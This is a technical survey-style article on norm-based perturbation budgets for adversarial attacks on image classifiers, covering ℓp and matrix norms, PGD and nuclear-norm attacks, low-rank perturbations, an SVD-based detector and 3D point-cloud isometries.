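# Norm-based perturbation budgets for adversarial examples and what they capture of imperceptibility

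## What is a perturbation budget, and why was it linked to invisibility?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In a common illustration, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then changes the values of many pixels by a tiny amount, and the network labels the photograph as another animal, though the two pictures look the same to a person. The alteration is called the perturbation, written δ. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size δ may have.

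Most researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single length. Many also take a small norm to mean that people cannot see the change. Arithmetic on the pixels can show whether a perturbation stays within a norm bound, but it cannot show whether people see the change, because that depends on human vision.

### Norms and norm balls

An image classifier is a function C that takes an image x, stored as a list of d numbers, and returns a label. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image and submits x + δ instead of x. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, that is, if C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the true label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the particular wrong label the attacker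 wants.

Without a limit on δ, the task is trivial because the attacker can replace the panda with a photograph of a truck. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which describes the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this description into goals, knowledge and capabilities. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's internals (a white-box attack) to access only to its answers (a black-box attack). The perturbation budget is part of the attacker's capabilities.

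Most budgets for images use an ℓp norm, defined as ‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). If a patch of four grey pixels changes from (120, 64, 200, 31) to (122, 63, 200, 33), the perturbation is δ = (2, −1, 0, 2), and its ℓ2 norm is √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3. The table compares this with a perturbation that changes a single pixel by 3.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (2, −1, 0, 2) | δ = (3, 0, 0, 0) |
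|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of nonzero entries | 3 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute values | 5 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 3 | 3 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value | 2 | 3 |

The two perturbations are the same size in ℓ2, but the scattered one is larger in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the concentrated one is larger in ℓ∞. Which one counts as smaller therefore depends on the choice of p. Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves the count unchanged. Conventions for what to count also vary. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count altered pixels, so a pixel that changes in all three colours counts once. All four measures ignore where in the picture the changes fall, whereas matrix norms at least take rows and columns into account.

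For a given p and ε, the attacker may use any image in the norm ball around x, which is the set of all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε. For ℓ2 this is an ordinary ball. For ℓ∞ it is a box with sides of length 2ε, since each value may change independently by up to ε in either direction.

### Two ways to pose the attack

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, set out the two standard problems side by side. In the constrained version the attacker fixes ε and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

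maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

Here J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label. In the minimum-norm version the attacker fixes the outcome and looks for the cheapest way to get it:

minimise ‖δ‖p subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y.

In practice x + δ must also be a valid image, with every value inside the permitted range.

Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest misclassified valid image. An adversarial example exists within a budget ε exactly when ε ≥ r(x). If we knew r(x) for every test image, we could work out the model's performance at every budget, while a constrained attack gives it at only one.

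Nobody can compute r(x) exactly for large networks in reasonable time, so attacks search for approximate solutions and can miss adversarial examples that exist. Measured robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*. Attack success rate, for untargeted attacks, is the share of originally correct images that the attack makes the model misclassify. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack flips 450 of those, robust accuracy is 45% and attack success rate is 50%.

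### Pixel scales and a step of PGD

Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many programs divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The perturbation (2, −1, 0, 2) has an ℓ∞ norm of 2 on the first scale and 2/255, or about 0.008, on the second. Its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms shrink by the same factor, and its ℓ0 count stays at 3. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value in the image up or down by as much as 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

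Researchers mix the conventions, sometimes within one paper. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The 8 is in levels, but the 0.3 is on the 0-to-1 scale and equals about 76 levels, so the MNIST budget is more than nine times the CIFAR-10 budget.

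That paper made projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard way to attack a model within a budget. PGD builds on the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced. Close to x the loss J is roughly linear, so J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input value. Under an ℓ∞ budget, g·δ is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, so δ = ε·sign(g) and the predicted rise in loss is ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. This rise can grow with the number of input values even though no value moves by more than ε, so individually negligible changes can add up to a wrong answer.

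The linear approximation gets worse as δ grows, so it helps to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this iterated version, with steps of a single pixel level. PGD also starts from a random point in the ball. Each round then has two parts:

1. Step: move every value by a small amount α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
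2. Project: return the result to the nearest point of the allowed set.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the new value for 8-bit images as min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}, where x is the original value and x′ is the value after the step. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 reaches 108 after four upward steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, so clipping returns it to 108. A pixel that starts at 252 stops at 255, the highest valid value. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker multiplies an oversized δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it to the permitted length without changing its direction.

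Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven such steps of size 2. It correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the same budget. No person looks at an image during the procedure. The clipping guarantees the norm bound, but any connection with what people see has to come from the choice of norm and ε.

### How a norm bound came to mean "imperceptible"

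In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and described the perturbations as imperceptible. Their minimum-norm attack searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, with all values kept between 0 and 1. They set no budget beforehand, and their description of the perturbations as imperceptible was an observation about the particular images the search produced, which were hard to tell from the originals. For AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, which is less than 2 levels out of 255 if they computed it as the root-mean-square change per pixel, their measure for MNIST.

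A result in the same paper shows why a budget is useful. On MNIST, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero, while larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused that network no errors. The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to the damage it does, so it is natural to ask what the worst perturbation of a given size can do.

Goodfellow and colleagues reversed the order and fixed the bound first. They based their argument for an ℓ∞ bound on how images are stored. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every entry of δ is below that precision. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used ε = 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after their network converted the input, and they called the change imperceptible. On MNIST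 they used 0.25, or about 64 levels. They defended that figure by noting that MNIST pixels are close to pure "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits easily. This argument is about legibility, since anyone comparing the two images would surely notice a change of 64 levels. So by 2014 ε was already used both for changes too fine to store and for obvious changes that leave a digit readable.

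Later papers mostly took the link from earlier work. Carlini and Wagner relied on previous research suggesting that ℓp norms approximate human perceptual distance reasonably well. They conceded that no metric measures it perfectly, declined to say which is best, and adopted ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because existing papers used them. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a popular collection of attack code, says that increasing ε makes an attack more likely to succeed but easier for a human to detect. Mądry and colleagues said they chose the set of allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity", took the ℓ∞ ball as a natural notion of it, and left fuller notions to future research.

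Benchmarks then standardized the budgets. RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations at publication, set ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, along with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the two CIFAR sets. Croce and colleagues took these thresholds from the literature and justified them by saying that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget, but they did not say that the change should be invisible. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets for CIFAR-10 also allow quite different sets of changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

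Some recent papers still equate a small ℓp norm with imperceptibility. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, states that ℓp constraints ensure imperceptibility. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) moves directly from pictures that seem identical to the human eye to a very small ‖x − x̃‖, as if this were the same condition in mathematical form. Other recent work, such as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), treats the ℓp budget simply as one of the attacker's capabilities.

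*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Of those 27, 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception well, 50% used them because other papers did, and the rest offered no justification. The sample is small, and a missing justification does not make a norm wrong, but these findings mean that the popularity of norm budgets is not evidence that they track perception.

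### Three jobs for one number

Part of the trouble is that researchers use ε for three purposes, each of which needs its own evidence. They use it to stand in for invisibility, to keep the true label unchanged, and to make attacks and defences comparable. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) draws part of this distinction by separating the goal of keeping an attack undetected from that of providing a meaningful test.

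Testing whether a change is invisible requires people to compare originals with altered images, as Sen and colleagues later had them do in a behavioural experiment. A norm ball may include images that look plainly different from the original and exclude others whose changes go unnoticed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that noticing a change also depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to hunt for differences. They also looked for a real system whose attackers would strictly need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case.

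Requiring that a perturbation preserve an image's label is a weaker demand than requiring that it be invisible. People will give the same label to two images they cannot tell apart, but they can also agree on the label of two images that look nothing alike. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will put up with it as long as they can follow the fight. Showing that a budget preserves labels takes evidence that people still name the altered images correctly, and they can stop doing so well before the budget looks absurd. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. They also report that MNIST examples at an ℓ2 distance of 4.5 could confuse a human.

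A norm budget can make defences comparable even if it doesn't model real threats well. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓp threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats perfectly, but they defend it because a precise bound makes a claim of robustness falsifiable. If a defence is claimed to be robust up to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5, an adversarial example at 1.4 counts against the claim, but one at 3 does not. The budget can also be used to check the attack, because every defence should fail when ε is unlimited. If one doesn't, the attack is probably broken. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow and colleagues intended the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues judged that the solutions had not carried over.

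Even as a standard for comparison, a single ε can mislead. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models and plotted accuracy over a range of budgets. The ranking of two defences against a given attack could change with the budget, so a ranking at 8/255 is good evidence about that budget but weaker evidence about anything else.

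## What do matrix norms measure in a changed image?

Pixel norms don't depend on where changes fall, so a faint band across the sky can have the same norm as speckle all over the picture. Matrix norms treat the changes to one colour channel as a matrix Δ with one entry per pixel, and their values depend on how closely the changes line up along rows and columns.

### Singular values and the Schatten norms

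Any matrix is a sum of simple layers. Each layer has a column profile u, a row profile v and a strength s, and it changes the pixel in row i and column j by s·uᵢ·vⱼ. A uniform brightening is a single layer with two flat profiles. A set of vertical stripes is also a single layer, since every row repeats the same pattern. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, picks layers whose profiles have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another:

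Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ, with s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sᵣ > 0.

The strengths are the singular values, the profiles are the singular vectors, and the number of layers, r, is the rank of the matrix. Geometrically, the singular values are the factors by which Δ stretches space along perpendicular directions.

Three norms follow from this list of strengths:

- The spectral norm σ(Δ) is the largest singular value, s₁.
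- The Frobenius norm ‖Δ‖F is √(s₁² + … + sᵣ²).
- The nuclear norm ‖Δ‖* is the sum s₁ + … + sᵣ.

The nuclear (p = 1), Frobenius (p = 2) and spectral (p = ∞) norms all belong to the Schatten family, which applies the ℓp formula to the singular values instead of the pixels. The Frobenius norm also equals the ℓ2 norm of the pixels, so a Frobenius budget is the same as an ℓ2 budget, and only the nuclear and spectral norms add anything new.

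For an n × n channel, the norms obey a chain of inequalities:

largest pixel change ≤ σ(Δ) ≤ ‖Δ‖F ≤ ‖Δ‖* ≤ √r·‖Δ‖F,

and ‖Δ‖F is at most n times the largest pixel change. A cap on any one of them therefore caps the others, but often only loosely.

A colour image has three such matrices, one per channel, and papers combine them differently. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) places the three channels along the diagonal of one large matrix, so the image's nuclear norm is the sum of the channels' nuclear norms. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) averages the nuclear norm over channels, which gives a third of that sum.

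### A 32 × 32 channel at ε = 8/255

The table compares four changes to one channel of a CIFAR-10 image. Three use the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 at every pixel, and the fourth exceeds it at a single pixel.

| Change to the channel | Largest pixel change | Spectral | Frobenius | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel up by 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Checkerboard of +8/255 and −8/255 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
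| Random choice of +8/255 or −8/255 at each pixel | 0.03 | about 0.36 | 1.00 | about 4.8 |
| One pixel up by 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The uniform shift has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is 32 × 8/255 ≈ 1.004, so all three norms equal that value. Random signs have the same Frobenius norm because every entry has the same absolute value as in the uniform shift, but they have no dominant pattern, so their energy spreads over all 32 singular values. For large grids of independent random signs, the largest singular value is close to 2ε√n and the average is close to 0.85ε√n. Here, the largest is about 0.36 and the sum is about 4.8.

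How much noise a budget allows depends on the norm. A spectral budget of 1 allows a uniform shift of 8 levels or random noise of roughly 22 levels. A nuclear budget of 1 allows the same uniform shift, but random noise of less than 2 levels. If people notice grain more readily than an even change in brightness, the nuclear norm ranks the two correctly. But that ranking has little to do with how fine the pattern is. The checkerboard alternates at every pixel, yet it has the same three norms as the uniform shift, as does a single pixel that changes from black to white.

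### Different pictures with the same norms

Reordering the rows or columns of Δ gives PΔQ, where P and Q are permutation matrices, and does not change its singular values. P and Q preserve all lengths, so they rearrange the entries of the profiles u and v without changing the strengths. For example, if a perturbation brightens a solid 6 × 6 square by 0.1, all three of its norms are 0.6. Reordering can spread the square into a regular lattice of 36 isolated pixels, and all three norms are still 0.6. The norms also stay the same if the square moves from a busy patch of grass to a clear sky.

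Unlike ℓp norms, the spectral and nuclear norms depend on whether changed pixels share rows and columns. Brightening 32 pixels by 0.1 along one row gives a change whose spectral, Frobenius and nuclear norms are all 0.57. Brightening 32 pixels along the diagonal instead lowers the spectral norm to 0.1 and raises the nuclear norm to 3.2. This is odd as a model of vision, because there is no reason to expect a diagonal line to be nearly six times as visible as a horizontal one, as the nuclear norm implies, or about a sixth as visible, as the spectral norm implies.

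Kumar uses the same invariance to explain why rotating a picture does not undo an attack. The argument works for mirror images and quarter turns, which only reorder rows and columns or swap rows with columns, but not for a 30-degree rotation, because no fixed pair of matrices P and Q rotates every picture by that angle.

### The nuclear-ball attack

The attacker's best step changes when a matrix norm replaces the ℓ∞ budget. To first order, a perturbation Δ raises the loss by the sum of the entrywise products of Δ and the gradient G. The table gives the perturbation that maximizes this sum under each budget, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular vectors from the SVD of G.

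| Budget ε on | Best perturbation | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | ε·sign(G) | ε × sum of absolute entries of G |
| Frobenius norm | εG/‖G‖F | ε‖G‖F |
| Spectral norm | ε(u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uᵣvᵣᵀ) | ε‖G‖* |
| Nuclear norm | εu₁v₁ᵀ | ε·σ(G) |

The last two rows mirror each other because the spectral and nuclear norms are dual. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies the spectral row to network training, where the matrix is an update to a layer's weights instead of a change to an image.

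Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, built an attack on the nuclear row. They capped the nuclear norm of the perturbation at a radius ρ and searched the resulting ball with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an old optimization method that never leaves the allowed set and so never has to project back onto it. Starting from Δ = 0, each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient G of the loss at the current image.
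2. Find the top singular pair u₁, v₁ of G and form the matrix ρu₁v₁ᵀ.
3. Search for the weight γ between 0 and 1 that works best.
4. Replace Δ with (1 − γ)Δ + γρu₁v₁ᵀ.

Step 2 needs only one pair of vectors because every matrix in the ball is a weighted average of rank-one matrices with nuclear norm ρ. A linear function therefore reaches its maximum at one of those rank-one matrices, and the top pair of singular vectors of G gives the largest rise. PGD on the same ball would need every singular value in every round, because projecting onto the ball means shrinking the singular values until their sum is at most ρ. After t rounds, a Frank-Wolfe perturbation has rank at most t, since each round adds one rank-one matrix. Kazemi and colleagues did not enforce the valid pixel range during the search and clipped only the final image.

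The table gives the percentage of images that each CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD examples still classified correctly after 20 rounds of the attack.

| Adversarially trained network | No attack | PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Nuclear radius 1 | Nuclear radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 44.3 | 3.1 |
| WideResNet | 85.1 | 52.5 | 43.2 | 2.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 2.6 |

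The perturbations that caused the collapse at radius 3 were also large. On ResNet-18 their mean ℓ2 norm was 3.37, twice the 1.68 of the PGD perturbations. The column for radius 1 is better evidence that structure matters, because the attack did somewhat more damage than PGD with a smaller mean ℓ2 norm of 1.38. Even this comparison is a little unfair to PGD, which limited the change to each pixel and did not try to minimize the ℓ2 norm.

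The mean nuclear norms were 0.91 at radius 1 and 3.88 for PGD. A matrix's nuclear norm cannot be below its Frobenius norm, so the nuclear norm of 0.91 is consistent with the Frobenius norm of 1.38 only if the nuclear norm is per channel and the Frobenius norm covers all three channels. If so, PGD's perturbations are a little more orderly than noise, because their nuclear norm in each channel is about 4.0 times their Frobenius norm, compared with 4.8 times for random signs.

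Kazemi and colleagues had a practical reason to want low-rank perturbations, which test an assumption behind ME-Net, a defence from 2019. ME-Net deletes random pixels and fills them in again, on the assumption that natural images are close to low rank and adversarial perturbations are not. On ResNet-18 with ME-Net, the nuclear attack at radius 3 reduced accuracy to 4.0% and PGD reduced it to 5.0%, but PGD lowered accuracy more on the two larger networks.

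Kazemi and colleagues judged by eye that every CIFAR-10 example at radius 1 looked identical to its original. They put the threshold for ImageNet at radius 10 and attributed the difference to more complex images, though larger images also spread the same nuclear norm over more pixels. Beyond the threshold, the perturbations made pictures look blurred, especially around heads and bodies. The attack can also confine the blur to chosen regions by capping the sum of the nuclear norms of separate groups of pixels. They argue that a viewer may mistake the blur for a camera fault, which is plausible in some settings, but they did not test this with viewers.

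A checkerboard has rank one and is perfectly sharp, so the nuclear norm does not by itself require blur. The smoothness must come from the gradients, whose leading singular vectors must have varied gradually across these images. *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2022), a journal article, continued this work on structured sets of perturbations.

### LoRa-PGD and the choice of yardstick

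LoRa-PGD, an attack by Savostianova and colleagues, fixes the rank directly by writing each channel's perturbation as a product UV of two thin matrices. For a 32 × 32 channel and rank 3, U is 32 × 3 and V is 3 × 32, so the attack adjusts 192 numbers per channel instead of 1,024. In each round it multiplies U by V, scales the product to the chosen size τ, adds it to the image and clips the result to the valid range. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to U and V and moves each matrix one normalized step in the direction that increases the loss. The experiments used ten rounds.

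They compared LoRa-PGD with ordinary PGD once at equal ℓ2 norms and once at equal nuclear norms. PGD had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. They tested four adversarially trained networks on each dataset, and the table shows the networks most and least robust to PGD. Each figure is the percentage of images whose predicted label the attack did not change. This differs slightly from robust accuracy as most papers define it, because it also counts images the network misclassified before the attack.

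| Network | PGD | 10% rank, equal ℓ2 | 10% rank, equal nuclear | 50% rank, equal nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 85.0 | 88.6 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10, least robust | 69.8 | 75.2 | 50.8 | 65.1 |
| ImageNet, most robust | 67.5 | 69.6 | 56.8 | 62.4 |
| ImageNet, least robust | 30.4 | 35.5 | 14.6 | 20.8 |

At equal ℓ2 norm and 10% rank, LoRa-PGD is two to five percentage points weaker than PGD on all of these networks, but it uses less than a fifth of the memory. At half rank and with a good starting point, the gap on the most robust CIFAR-10 network shrinks to less than one point.

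At equal nuclear norm, LoRa-PGD outperforms PGD in every comparison. Savostianova and colleagues explain that PGD has to spread its nuclear norm over many singular directions, while a low-rank attack can put it all into the sensitive ones. A simpler explanation is that matching the nuclear norm makes the low-rank perturbation larger in ℓ2 (Frobenius) norm. The nuclear norm of a rank-3 matrix is at most √3 ≈ 1.7 times its Frobenius norm. As a rough estimate, if PGD's perturbation has a nuclear-to-Frobenius ratio of 4.8, as random signs do, a rank-3 perturbation with the same nuclear norm must be at least 2.8 times as large in ℓ2, or about 1.4 instead of 0.5. With the ratio of 4.0 implied by the figures of Kazemi and colleagues, the minimum is still about 1.15.

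The table supports this reading. The second and third columns of figures come from the same attack at the same rank and differ mainly in the size of the perturbation. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network, that difference lowers the figure from 88.6% to 71.8%. At 50% rank, where matching nuclear norms raises the ℓ2 norm by only about a fifth, most of the advantage over PGD disappears. The experiment shows that a nuclear-norm budget favors low-rank attacks, but not that these attacks find weaknesses PGD misses. A fair test of that would be to rerun PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 1.2 or 1.4.

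The nuclear norm would still be the better budget if people found a rank-3 change of length 1.4 no more visible than a noisy change of length 0.5. Savostianova and colleagues think something like this is true. They inspected CIFAR-10 examples from both comparisons and found all the attacks similarly imperceptible. This is weak support because they judged tiny images themselves, without a controlled comparison.

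### How low is the rank of an adversarial perturbation?

LoRa-PGD started from the observation that PGD perturbations already seem close to low rank. Savostianova and colleagues measured the relative change in each singular value of 5,000 attacked images and found that the smaller values changed most. This is at best indirect evidence that the perturbations are close to low rank. As Kumar pointed out in 2018, a perturbation moves no singular value of the image by more than σ(Δ), the perturbation's own largest singular value, so the large ones barely change in relative terms while the small ones can change a great deal. Full-rank random noise would also mostly affect the smaller values.

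Liu, Shi and colleagues repeated the measurement with two attacks and several types of network in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026). About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. They concluded that the perturbations are inherently low rank, but a small change in an image's singular values does not imply a low-rank perturbation. For example, reordering the rows of a photograph changes none of its singular values, yet the difference between the original and reordered photographs can have high rank.

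In a second, more direct test in the same paper, Liu and colleagues kept only the top 20% of singular values in perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the median ℓ2 norm rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Removing singular values can only reduce this norm, so they presumably enlarged the trimmed perturbations until they fooled the network again. If so, fooling the network without the other 80% of singular values required a median norm only about 7% larger.

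Liu and colleagues also offer a proof about a different kind of rank. For a network with C classes, the Jacobian is the matrix whose C rows are the gradients of the class scores. Near the image the network is roughly linear, and the shortest perturbation that makes class k overtake the true class y is then a multiple of the difference between rows k and y. It therefore lies in a space of at most C dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixels. The proof is correct, but it limits which directions are available in the space of all images, and a single direction, laid out as a grid of pixels, can be a matrix of full rank. The linear combinations in the title of Paniagua et al. (2025), *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, are likewise of singular vectors of the Jacobian, so they are not evidence about the matrix Δ either.

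The clearest measurement of Δ itself comes from *SRAP* (Cho, Ko and Kang, 2026), which uses PGD to add perturbations to portraits so that face-swapping software cannot copy the person's identity. Across ten portraits of 512 × 512 pixels, the top 50 of the perturbations' 512 singular values held 83% of the energy, meaning the sum of squared changes. In random noise of that size, the top 50 would hold only about 31%. *SRAP* also compares one perturbation's singular values with those of the same pixel changes in shuffled order. About 31 singular values were above 2√n times the standard deviation, the edge for random noise that gave 0.36 in the 32 × 32 example. Further down the list, the two sets of values became hard to tell apart. So these perturbations look like a few dozen structured layers on top of something close to noise. The evidence is narrow, since it covers only ten portraits and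 attacks on a face encoder, but it measures the perturbation's own spectrum against a proper baseline.

The noisy remainder is also mostly fine grain. After removing the top 50 layers, Cho and colleagues classed 93% of the remaining energy as high-frequency, compared with 42% for the whole perturbation. They caution that rank and spatial frequency have no fixed relation, as the checkerboard also shows. Their method trims the perturbation to 50 layers at every PGD step and restricts it to the parts of the picture that matter most for identity.

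At the same ℓ∞ budget of 12/255, the trimmed perturbations scored 0.025 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, while the best rival method scored 0.143 but disrupted identity more. Part of the improvement in LPIPS is again because the trimmed perturbations are smaller. The reported signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a typical change of about 3.6 levels per pixel for the trimmed perturbations and 6.1 for the rival. The result is good evidence that perturbations within the same ℓ∞ budget can differ greatly in quality, but weaker evidence that low rank itself makes a change hard to see.

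In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020) had earlier claimed a connection between rank and what people and networks each rely on. They reduced ImageNet photographs to the top k layers of each channel, which blurs them, and tested networks on the results. An ordinary network became much more accurate between rank 50 and rank 100, although they saw nothing in the added layers that would be meaningful to a viewer. An adversarially trained network depended far less on those layers and outperformed the ordinary one on low-rank images by more than 20 percentage points. Jere and colleagues proposed image rank as a measure of distortion closer to human vision than ℓp norms, again based on their own inspection.

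Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, found a related difference between kinds of random noise. They studied networks with batch normalization, a common component that rescales values inside the network. One kind of noise changed only the singular values of the image and kept its singular vectors. Other kinds changed pixels, rows or columns independently, which introduced new singular vectors. With equal energy before clipping, the first kind harmed a CIFAR-10 network much less than the others. In one illustration, the network still classified a handwritten 5 correctly after strong noise of the first kind made it look more like an 8 to a person, but it failed when the pixel noise was barely noticeable.

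A norm of Δ is computed from the perturbation alone, so no Schatten norm can measure how the perturbation relates to the image. Suppose two perturbations have the same singular values, but one is built from the image's own singular vectors and the other from unrelated ones. They have the same size under every Schatten norm, yet the experiments suggest that networks react to them very differently.

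### Kumar's detector

Before anyone proposed nuclear-norm attacks, Kumar tried to use singular values to detect adversarial perturbations. In a typical clean image, the first few singular values are much larger than the rest. In one image of a handwritten 2, for example, only the first five stand out. A perturbation that is small relative to the whole image can still be large relative to the smaller singular values, so it should be detectable there.

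The test needs only clean training images. Kumar picked the first position m at which, in 95% of these images, the singular value is at most 1% of that image's largest. For each image, he added up the squares of the singular values from position m onwards. A new image passes as clean if its sum lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training images' sums, so the test wrongly flags about 10% of clean images.

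Kumar tried the test against the fast gradient sign method, PGD and a variant with momentum. On MNIST it caught every adversarial image at budgets from 0.01 to 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it caught 90% at 0.01 but only 78% to 81% at 0.3, although by the reasoning behind the test, larger perturbations should be easier to detect. At a budget of 0.0001 the test failed, as expected. Random signs of that size on a 32 × 32 channel have a spectral norm near 0.001, while a uniform mid-grey channel has a top singular value of 16, so the perturbation is too small to detect even in the tail of the singular values.

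A false alarm rate of 10% is a serious problem in practice. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, about a hundred clean images set off the alarm for each real attack. The larger problem is that the attackers in these experiments did not know about the test. An attacker who does can build the perturbation entirely from the image's leading singular vectors, those before position m. As long as the leading values stay the largest, this leaves the tail unchanged, apart from the effects of clipping and rounding. Such an attack is plausible, since Kazemi and colleagues mention earlier attacks that searched only among an image's top singular vectors to save computation.

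Later work has used the same decomposition to clean images instead of flagging them. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes SVD as a defence that rebuilds the input from its largest singular values before the network receives it. *Singular Regularization with Information Bottleneck Improves Model's Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports an experiment closer to Kumar's idea. The experiment combined the singular vectors of adversarial images with the singular values of the clean originals. Accuracy rose under every attack, though the paper calls the gain slight in one place and significant in another. Some of the harm evidently comes from changes to the singular values. A defender could not use this method directly, because it requires the clean image.

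## How does restricted isometry measure the distortion of a 3D shape?

Pixel norms and matrix norms measure how far the numbers in an input have moved, which works badly for 3D shapes. Turning a model of a chair by 90 degrees changes most of its coordinates a great deal, but its shape stays the same. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the transformation instead of the change in coordinates. Their measure is zero for every rotation and reflection, and it grows as a transformation stretches or squashes the shape. They also present it as a universal standard for comparing attacks across datasets.

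### Point clouds and isometries

A point cloud is a list of points in space, usually on the surface of an object. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce them, and researchers also sample them from computer-drawn models. A cloud of m points is a matrix P with m rows and three columns, one for each coordinate. It contains no texture or shading, so people judge its shape mostly from depth and outline, as *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) notes. That paper also observes that people easily spot the changes an early point-cloud attack makes, although they can hardly tell adversarial images from the originals.

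An isometry is a transformation that preserves the distance between every pair of points. Zhao and colleagues ignore shifts in position, because centring the point cloud removes them. The remaining isometries are rotations, reflections and combinations of the two. Each one sends a point p to Ap, where A is a 3 × 3 matrix with AᵀA = I, which means that the columns of A have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Three angles, one per axis, can describe any rotation.

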